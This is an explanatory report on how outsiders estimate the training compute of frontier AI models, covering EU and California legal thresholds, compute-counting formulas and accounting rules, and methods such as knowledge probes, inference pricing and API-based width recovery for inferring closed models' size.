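# Estimating the training compute of frontier AI models from outside the developer

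## What is training compute, and why estimate it from outside?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is the usual measure of the size of a training effort, and the European Union and California now both attach legal duties to models whose training compute exceeds a fixed number. The developer, the company or institution that trains the model, can calculate the figure from its own records, but almost everyone else has to estimate it from what they can learn about the model or the machines used to train it.

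### How training uses up operations

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

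In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes answers or attempts whole tasks, such as repairing a program. An automatic check or another model scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes operations both to produce the attempts and to learn from them.

Training a model comes down to multiplying and adding numbers. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can reach 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it could perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s a week, or about 4,000 of them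 three months.

The notation 10^25 stands for a 1 followed by 25 zeros, so 10^26 is ten times as much. Analysts compare such figures by factors rather than differences, mainly because an estimate of training compute is a product of several uncertain quantities, so the errors multiply. Someone who overstates both the number of chips and the length of the training run by 50% ends up 2.25 times too high, whatever the size of the model. A factor-of-3 error on an estimate of 10^25 FLOP means 90% confidence that the true value lies between 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. Factors also translate into time. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes roughly twenty months.

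### The legal thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's September 2025 law, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the text in the legal archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release one, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. Both laws rely on developers to calculate the training compute of their own models.

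Regulators chose this number for practical reasons. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities, is easy to calculate, and is available before the model exists, because developers plan their runs in advance. They add that others, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can verify it. This helps less when a developer owns its data centres. Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a crude proxy for risk, and recommend it only as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve closer examination.

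The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what the EU asks of developers. A developer should estimate its training compute before the large pretraining run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how the developer arrived at it. The developer may use any method, as long as the true value is, in its own "best judgement", within 30% of the reported one. For the Commission's sample entry of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, that allows a true value from about 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. The margin is there partly because developers must estimate before training ends. Within that margin, a developer that honestly expects 9 × 10^24 could finish above the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^25, so the Commission also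 wants it to keep monitoring the total and to notify if the total crosses the threshold.

The total also depends on what is counted, so two people can honestly report different figures for the same model. The Commission wants developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that the developer keeps private, even data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The Commission excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose outputs the developer uses to teach a smaller one. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on selected material), reinforcement learning or other material modification. The public dataset behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* adds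 up pretraining and fine-tuning. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought it best to count pretraining alone, since later stages usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Developers have expanded reinforcement learning a great deal since then, so an outsider who leaves it out can now miss a substantial part of the total.

Neither law provides for a routine check of the number. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself and, since August 2026, fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also classify a model as posing systemic risk when the developer failed to notify. But it first needs some reason to suspect a missing notification, and the records it would then request are the developer's own. It also keeps what it receives confidential, so the public does not see the figures developers report.

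California does not collect a training compute figure. The report that SB 53 requires covers such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The group was campaigning against the law as a national model, so it had reason to stress the gaps. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable and describes SB 53 as trusting developers to disclose while empowering government bodies to verify their claims about risk. But those claims concern safety practices, and the report treats which companies the rules should cover as a choice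 California still has to make. The legislature seems to have recognised the difficulty, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The statute does not say how those parties would verify them.

### How little developers disclose

Developers mostly do not publish their training compute, so outsiders usually have to estimate it rather than check a published figure. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026), written for the research publisher Our World in Data, charts the training compute of notable models since 1950. Most points on the chart are indirect estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more, according to the article. Epoch grades its confidence in each estimate,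 and errors that large apply to the roughest ones. If an estimate of 10^25 FLOP could be off by a factor of 30, the true value could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes both the European and the Californian threshold.

Many models have no training compute estimate. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half the models are missing from the chart, and that most of the missing ones are at the frontier. On Ritchie's timeline of leading models, no model has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate from anyone else.

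Ritchie and her co-authors want the number to help work out how much of AI progress comes from using more compute and how much from better methods, which nobody outside the developers can tell. This purpose has little to do with enforcement. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so progress that depends on compute should run into physical limits, while progress from algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute, might not. Ritchie's team points out that developers already have the figures and could release them at once. A likely reason they don't is that rivals could compare a model's training compute with its test scores to see how efficient the developer's methods are.

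Developers do disclose some information. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs and gives a snapshot of how it allocates its compute. That allocation is useful to know, but it is a different quantity from the training compute of a particular model.

Even developers who release their models' parameters for anyone to download rarely document their training compute fully. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 such releases, from 17 model families, against 24 criteria taken from an existing transparency index. Only two releases met the criterion for the compute used in the final training run. Others gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail about the method or the stage of training. In 24 comparisons between one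 release and the next in the same family, the later release met fewer criteria in 11 cases and more in six. On the compute criteria, there were ten losses and six gains. Releases from the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from meeting six criteria to meeting three.

In the same audit, developers disclosed the size of the training data for 37 of the 41 releases. An outsider can count the parameters, and so can calculate pretraining compute for most of these models even though the developer never states it. This method doesn't work for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Islam and Zaman had no closed models in their sample, and most of the leading models are closed, so their results probably overstate disclosure at the frontier.

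### Three uses of an outside estimate

An outside estimate is one made without the developer's cooperation. Such estimates can serve different purposes, and an error that doesn't matter for one purpose can make the estimate useless for another.

The least demanding use requires only a best guess, which is the most likely value with a range around it. Researchers need such guesses for many models to study trends. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) fitted a forecast to 296 of Epoch's data points and predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. An error on one model hardly matters in this kind of work, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but a bias shared by all the estimates does not.

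A regulator who wants to know whether a model crossed a threshold does not need an exact figure, as long as the whole range of the estimate falls on one side. If estimates can be off by a factor of 5 in either direction, an estimate of 10^27 FLOP is enough to show that a model is above 10^26, because the low end of the range is 2 × 10^26. An estimate of 2 × 10^26 is not enough, because the range starts at 4 × 10^25. Outsiders have disagreed even about roughly where current models sit. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, no current model met the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, which was several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above current training runs. According to *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, three models were already over it. Brookings' claim of such a large gap is hard to defend, because Kumar and Manning,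 working from Epoch's estimates, put Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, within a factor of two of the threshold, and count two public models above it by April 2025.

Testing a declaration is harder still. A declaration is a developer's report, to an authority or the public, of how much training compute it used, or only of which side of a threshold that amount falls on. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), for example, relays a statement by Anthropic's chief science officer that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a developer that used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP declares half that amount, 8 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. An outside estimate centered exactly on the true value, but uncertain by a factor of 5 in either direction, would run from 3.2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^26, and the false declaration would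 fall well within that range. An investigator could demand a closer match before accepting a declaration, but this would cause more false alarms, in which a truthful developer comes under suspicion because the estimate was wrong.

A developer might also declare nothing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, considers the verification of both declared and undeclared training runs. With an undeclared run, an outsider has no figure to compare against and has to notice that the training took place.

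Erben and colleagues describe two ways to calculate training compute, and outside estimates use both. An analyst can start from the model, inferring its size and the amount of its training data, or inferring its scale from its performance, and then work out how many operations such training would need. Or the analyst can start from the hardware, using chip sales, power records and images of data centres to establish how many chips the developer had, how fast they ran and for how long.

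## How is training compute calculated when the details are known?

Once a developer has published the details of a model or its training hardware, simple arithmetic on either gives the training compute. Developers have published both sets of figures for only a few strong models. One is Beam, which Reflection announced in October 2026 and described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Counting the operations

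The usual formula for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training program calculates how the error depends on each parameter, to adjust that parameter, and how the error depends on each layer's inputs, to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each of these calculations takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations, for a total of six. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the group fills gaps in its database, uses the same one-to-two ratio of forward to backward operations.

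Only active parameters count, because many recent models use a small part of themselves at a time. Most of Beam's layers contain 256 alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through eight of them. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters in all but uses 23.4 billion for any one token. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

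It is easy to put the wrong number into this formula. Using all 501.3 billion parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25, about 21 times too high. Using the 13.7 trillion different tokens in Beam's dataset would give 1.9 × 10^24, over 40% too low, because the model went through much of the text more than once, for a total of 23.8 trillion tokens. Some sources also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the result.

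The formula leaves out the operations a model uses to compare tokens with one another. Reflection puts these at about 2% of Beam's total pretraining compute. The share is larger when a model trains on longer stretches of text.

### Counting chip time

The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

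Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips over 21.9 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so all the chips running at full speed would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Average utilisation was 18% while training was running. For 23% of that time, the run made no lasting progress, because it crashed and restarted 103 times, losing some work each time, and other jobs used the cluster for 1.7 days. Multiplying the full-speed total by 0.18 for utilisation and 0.77 for the remaining share of the time gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, within 10% of the count from parameters and tokens.

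An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but not the utilisation would have made a much less accurate estimate. Assuming 30–50% utilisation gives 7.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 2.3 to 3.9 times the counted figure, and the upper end wrongly puts Beam's pretraining above the EU threshold. Epoch generally treats an estimate with an assumed utilisation as accurate to within a factor of 3. Assuming 40% for Beam gives about 3.1 times the counted figure, just outside that range.

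Beam's utilisation may not be unusual. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a much smaller model, reports average utilisation of 21% and a peak of 31%. Meta achieved a higher 38–43% with Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). These are only a few runs, but they suggest that 30–50% is too narrow a range to assume for a developer that has not disclosed its utilisation. For this reason, Epoch prefers to count operations when it has the figures.

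Peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and recent Nvidia chips can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 37 billion active parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. Counting operations gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as for Beam. That implies 35% utilisation of the H800's 16-bit peak, which is about 989 trillion FLOP/s. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and utilisation of the 8-bit peak was only 17%. Either percentage gives the right total when used with the peak it was calculated from, but combining the 35% with the 8-bit peak would give 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the true figure.

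The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their number format, and Epoch also counts this way. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic therefore doesn't lower a developer's legal total, although it lets chips do about twice as many operations in the same time.

### Checking one set of figures against the other

If a declaration gives both the model figures and the hardware figures, an investigator can calculate the run's implied utilisation by dividing the counted operations by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed. For Beam it is 13%, close to the 14% that Reflection's percentages imply. A result above 100% is impossible, and one much above 50% would need explaining. A very low result suggests that the chips did work that the declaration leaves out. If Reflection had reported a third of its tokens but the true chip time, the implied utilisation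 would have been 4%, which would have contradicted its other figures.

A false declaration can still pass this check. The developer supplies all the numbers, so it can cut the tokens and the chip time by the same factor, which leaves the implied utilisation unchanged. It can also leave a whole stage of training out of both. A developer that reports its chip time honestly can still understate its tokens. If DeepSeek had declared 5.6 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, with the same chip-hours, the implied utilisation would have been 13%. Beam achieved that utilisation, so the figure alone would not prove the declaration false, even though the declared compute would have been too low by a factor of 2.6.

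Two reported figures can agree simply because one was calculated from the other, in which case the agreement isn't evidence that either is correct. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly its reported total of 2.664 million chip-hours, but the first figure is presumably the total divided by the number of tokens. A check is strong evidence only if at least one input comes from outside the developer. Anyone can download an open model and count its parameters, but the files don't record how many tokens the model processed or how long the chips ran.

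### What belongs in the total

For some models, how reinforcement learning is counted now affects the total more than any other choice about what to count. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each token in this stage, two to generate the token and six to learn from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a forward pass through a reference model, which the training program compares with the model being trained. This adds two more operations per parameter for each token if the two models are the same size.

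Reflection used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam, or 2.2 times the chip-hours of pretraining. The model made over 100 million attempts at tasks. At eight operations per parameter per token, every 10,000 tokens in the average attempt add about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The chip-time formula gives a wide range because Reflection doesn't report utilisation for this stage. About 80% of the chips were generating attempts, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that generating text with this kind of model leaves most of a chip's computing capacity idle. If utilisation was 2%, reinforcement learning took 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 4.5 × 10^24. If it was 13%, as in pretraining, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. The lower figure is more plausible, but the published chip-hours aren't enough to confirm it.

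It is also unclear whether the four-week reinforcement learning campaign counts toward Beam's training compute. Reflection trained two specialist models, one in that campaign and one for conversation and safety, then used both to teach a third copy, which it released as Beam. This is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Read literally, the Commission's exemption for teacher models covers the whole campaign, which used more than two-thirds of the combined chip-hours of pretraining and reinforcement learning. A regulator could reply that the Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the campaign plainly contributed to Beam's.

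Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 model. The widely quoted cost of about $6 million leaves out what DeepSeek spent on training R1. They want developers to count everything they spend on the way to the final system, with exceptions for free public resources and for work done only to reduce risks to society. They credited a draft of the Commission's guidelines with counting teacher models, but the Commission exempted them in the final version. The two sets of rules differ on several other points:

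| Type of compute | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training an existing open model that the developer builds on | Count | Exclude, unless the developer itself released it recently |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Need not count | Count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count | Count |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Need not count | Count, though general research is a grey area |
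| Training done only to reduce risks | Count | Exclude |

The first row matters most for developers who start from someone else's model. *Thomson* (2026), for example, describes how an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family was trained further. Suppose the added stages of such a project took 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the original model's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as Beam's. Under the Commission's rule, the total would be 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times what Casper's team would count.

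Repeated calculations can make a measurement of a developer's chips higher than the developer's own figure. To save memory, a training program can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass, as Reflection did in reinforcement learning. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform eight operations per parameter for each token the model learns from, instead of six. The measurement would therefore be a third higher than the figure the Commission asks the developer to report for this part of the work.

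Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts only if the data is private. *It's All Training* (2026) describes four small models trained on text that other models had generated. Producing the final dataset took 6,145 chip-hours, or about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 20%. Including the exploratory work raises this to 16,044 chip-hours, or about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Dividing the final dataset's compute equally among the four models gives 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP each. The dataset is public, however, so the figure under the Commission's rule could be zero. None of these figures includes the project's more than 81,000 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

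Exploratory work made up 62% of the chip-hours in that project. Other developers seldom reveal the share. DeepSeek says that its chip-hours exclude earlier research and experiments, but doesn't say how large those were. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) breaks down about 53,000 chip-hours by stage but leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. These omissions are allowed under the Commission's rules, but they make it harder to compare a declaration with an estimate based on a developer's hardware, since the same chips may have been used for both the experiments and the final run.

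In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measurement was not critical, because the compute used for pretraining was growing so fast. That is reasonable for studying trends, because a discrepancy of 30% amounts to a few months of growth. The method matters more for a model like Beam, whose total could fall on either side of a legal threshold depending on how much of its reinforcement learning is counted. Casper's team proposes that developers submit an itemised account listing the compute for each activity, the method of calculation and the reason for leaving anything out. An investigator could use this account to recalculate the total under a different rule and to see which stages to look for in the hardware records.

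## Can a closed model's size and training data be inferred by using it?

Outsiders can't count a closed model's parameters directly, but analysts have estimated its size from its answers, response times and price, all of which are available to anyone with an account. Calculating pretraining compute requires both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, and very little that a user can observe depends on the number of tokens.

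### Testing what a model remembers

A model can calculate a sum, but it can reliably give the year a small town in Maine was founded only if training stored that year in its parameters. According to experiments cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a model can store only roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so one that remembers more such facts should have more parameters. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, based a test on this idea, published it in April 2026 and revised it in July.

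The test relies on rare facts because even small models learn the common ones, which appear thousands of times in the training text. Rarer facts are far more numerous, and only larger models have room for many of them. Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, ranging from the capital of Norway in the first tier to the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist and the river that a minor Russian river flows into in the last. Li sorted the questions by putting them to six reference models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and noting the weakest model that answered each one correctly. The last tier holds the questions that all six got wrong. Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, leaving 1,311. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly in each tier, averaged over the seven tiers.

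Li then tested 93 open models of known size, from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Their scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size:

score ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Ten times as many parameters therefore add about 16 percentage points to the score. Li estimates a closed model's size by solving the line's equation for the number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives 10^((0.826 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159), or about 4,700 billion parameters.

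Size accounts for 91% of the variation in the open models' scores. To test the line, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line to the others and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of 3. The 90% range is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so GPT-5.5 could have from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. For GPT-4.1 the range is 0.7 to 6.9 trillion, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is 0.9 to 9.6 trillion. The range is wide because doubling a model's size raises its score by less than five points, and other differences between models can easily change the score by more than that. For the largest models the range is probably too narrow, since Li had only two calibration points above a trillion parameters.

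The relation seems stable over time. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored no better than older ones of the same size. By contrast, on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of a given size improved by about two points a month, so an analyst who used that test to estimate size would soon overestimate the size of newer models.

### How much the estimate depends on scoring and refusals

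The first version of the test estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems. Li had deducted a point for each wrong answer, but the code then raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, which guess often, so it flattened the line relating score to model size and inflated the estimates for high scorers. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had an incorrect reference answer. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to 1.5 trillion. Li conceded at the time that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and dropped the deduction in July.

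| Version | Estimate for GPT-5.5 (parameters) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion |
| Sturb and LawrenceC, corrected | 1.5 trillion | 0.26–8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15 trillion |

The revision is an improvement, but the fit to open models can't be used to determine which scoring rule is right for closed ones. Li tried several penalties for wrong answers, and the line fitted the open models about equally well each time, while the estimates for some closed models changed by a factor of 2 or 3. The factor of 3.2 measures the error under one scoring rule and doesn't include the uncertainty about which rule to use.

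Refusals can cause even larger errors. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, a difference that corresponds to a factor of 22 in size on Li's line. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. Li thinks the newer model probably still had most of the knowledge but declined to give it. Letting a model reason before it answers can matter almost as much. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17 points, equivalent to a factor of 12 in size, although the parameters were the same.

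A developer could make a model look smaller by training it to refuse obscure questions. The motive for making a model look larger is less clear, but overestimates also happen by accident. Li's line puts Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its true size.

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tested models' memory of famous texts instead of rare facts. The method gives a model between 4 and 24 tokens from one of 37 works, such as *Hamlet* or the US Constitution, and asks for the next word. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in training data coverage should matter less. For 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token, the estimates were all within a factor of 2 of the true size. For 16 mixture-of-experts models, which like Beam use only some of their parameters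 for each token, Nikolić could give only a lower bound. The bounds were all correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For GPT-4.1 the bound is 111 billion parameters, which is consistent with Li's range but far below it. Nikolić also assumes that the developer is not trying to hide the model's size, and an investigator checking a suspicious declaration could not assume this.

### From total to active parameters

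Memory tests measure the wrong quantity for calculating the training compute of mixture-of-experts models. Such a model stores facts across all its experts, including those that a given token doesn't use, so its score should reflect its total parameters, whereas training compute depends on the active ones. In Li's data, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in these models' scores and active parameters for 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC think this comparison, which was also in the first version, exaggerates the difference, because most models in the sample have similar numbers of active parameters. When they compared typical prediction errors instead, active parameters did only about 13% worse. Storage across all the experts is still the more natural explanation for the scores, and nobody has shown that the test can recover active parameters separately.

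An analyst therefore has to guess the ratio of total to active parameters, which varies widely among open models. The ratio is about 6 for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which uses 47 billion of its 300 billion parameters at a time. It is 21 for Beam and 27 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which uses 3 billion of its 80 billion. A guess of 13 would be wrong by about a factor of 2 at either extreme. If closed models vary about as much as open ones, combining this error with the factor of 3.2 for total parameters gives roughly a factor-of-4 error for active parameters.

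### What prices and speed reveal

Generating text takes chip time, which costs money, so a model's price limits how large it can be. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, sets out the relationship. For each token it produces, a model's parameters have to travel from a chip's memory to its processor, which then performs two operations with each. For a single user, moving the parameters takes far longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore handle many users' requests as a batch, so that reading the parameters once serves all of them. If every parameter is active and memory is the bottleneck:

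chip time per token ≈ (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ (batch size × memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read per second. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million output tokens and spends half of that on chips. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, the rental price Erdil assumes, $5 pays for 9,000 seconds, or 9 milliseconds per token. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and a parameter stored in 16 bits takes up two bytes. With 30 requests in a batch:

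parameters ≈ 0.009 × 30 × (3.35 × 10^12) ÷ 2 ≈ 450 billion

The analyst can look up the price and the chip's specifications but has to assume the profit margin and the batch size. The estimate falls to 90 billion parameters if chips account for 20% of the price and the batch holds 15 requests, and rises to 1.4 trillion if chips account for 80% and the batch holds 60.

The speed of a model's replies also puts an upper limit on its size. At 100 tokens per second, each token has to be ready in 10 milliseconds, and one H100 can read about 17 billion 16-bit parameters in that time. A provider can spread a larger model over many chips that read in parallel, but the chips then have to exchange results, which takes time. Erdil calculates that this delay grows with the number of chips until adding more makes the model slower, so every model has a maximum speed, whatever the provider spends. Fast replies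 can therefore rule out a very large model, but slow replies are weaker evidence of a large one because the provider may be using big batches to save money.

Erdil checked a version of these calculations against two open models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The fastest provider's speeds were within about a factor of 2 of the predicted maximum, and its prices were less than twice the estimated cost of renting the chips. But any company can sell access to an open model, which keeps margins down, while only the developer and its partners can sell access to a closed one. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that many closed models carry a substantial mark-up. Even for open models, prices are a noisy guide to size. MIRI found that different providers' prices for the same model often vary by a factor of 10. *When Is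 the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that models with similar numbers of active parameters can have different prices, and that many providers seem to set their prices close to the developer's.

Prices don't clearly indicate the number of active parameters either. The amount of arithmetic depends on active parameters, but different tokens in a batch use different experts, so the chips have to read many more parameters than any one token needs. If each token used eight of 256 experts, as in Beam, and chose them evenly, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in each layer. This may help explain why MIRI found that providers often price a mixture-of-experts model as if it were an ordinary model with a parameter count between its active and total counts, usually closer to the total.

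Analysts have used price and speed to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In December 2024 it cost $10 per million output tokens and produced 100 to 150 tokens per second, while the original GPT-4 cost $60 per million. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) inferred from this that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters in total, about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but said the figure could easily be off by a factor of 2. The estimate also depends on GPT-4 having 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has never confirmed. The memory tests are compatible with Erdil's estimate. Nikolić's lower bound for GPT-4o is 111 billion parameters, and its score on Li's test corresponds to about 390 billion, with a range from 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. Because these methods make different assumptions, their agreement is some evidence that GPT-4o had a few hundred billion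 parameters, but OpenAI has not published its size.

### Recovering a model's internal width

In 2024, two research teams, led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson, found a much more precise way to learn one fact about a closed model's design, its internal width. At each step, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands or more, from a much shorter list of internal numbers. The width is the length of that list. Because the scores all come from the short list, they follow regular patterns, and a researcher can work out the width from enough scores from different prompts. Both teams relied on features of commercial services that let users see or adjust token scores. Providers have since removed or restricted those features, which blocks the original methods.

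In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate models' width and total parameters using only the access that providers still allow. Across 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, their width estimates were off by 23% on average. Their estimates of total parameters, based on response times, had an average error of about 53% for models above 3 billion parameters, even assuming the width was known exactly. The full method typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. Some services don't reveal any token scores, so the method can't recover the width of their models.

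Width alone is not enough to calculate compute, because two models of the same width can differ in number of layers, number of experts and length of training.

### Estimating the training tokens

Training on more text doesn't change a model's size, speed or running cost. It can improve the model's recall of facts, since a model is more likely to recall a fact that appeared often in its training data, but analysts can't separate this effect from the effect of size using a test score. They therefore mostly have to infer the number of training tokens from what other developers do.

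One way to estimate a model's training data is to multiply its parameter count by an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best performance for a given amount of training compute. But this rule leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer with many users can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens than the rule recommends, a practice known as overtraining. Erdil cites the surge in demand after ChatGPT as a major reason developers adopted it. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion. An outsider who applied the same ratio to both models would have missed a more than sevenfold increase in training compute, even knowing their exact sizes.

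The ratio of training tokens to parameters varies too much among modern models for any single value to be reliable. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, had about 38 tokens per parameter, while DeepSeek-V3 had 400 per active parameter and Beam had just over 1,000. The token totals are much closer together, at about 15 trillion for the Llama and DeepSeek models and 23.8 trillion for Beam. It therefore seems better to guess a closed model's total directly from other models of the same period than to derive it from the parameter count. A guess of 25 trillion with a factor-of-3 error would cover about 8 to 75 trillion. This approach assumes that closed developers behave roughly like open ones, which outsiders can't confirm.

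The supply of text sets only a loose upper limit on the size of a model's training data. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion estimate is more than twelve times what Beam used. Developers can also go beyond the public stock by buying private text or generating synthetic data.

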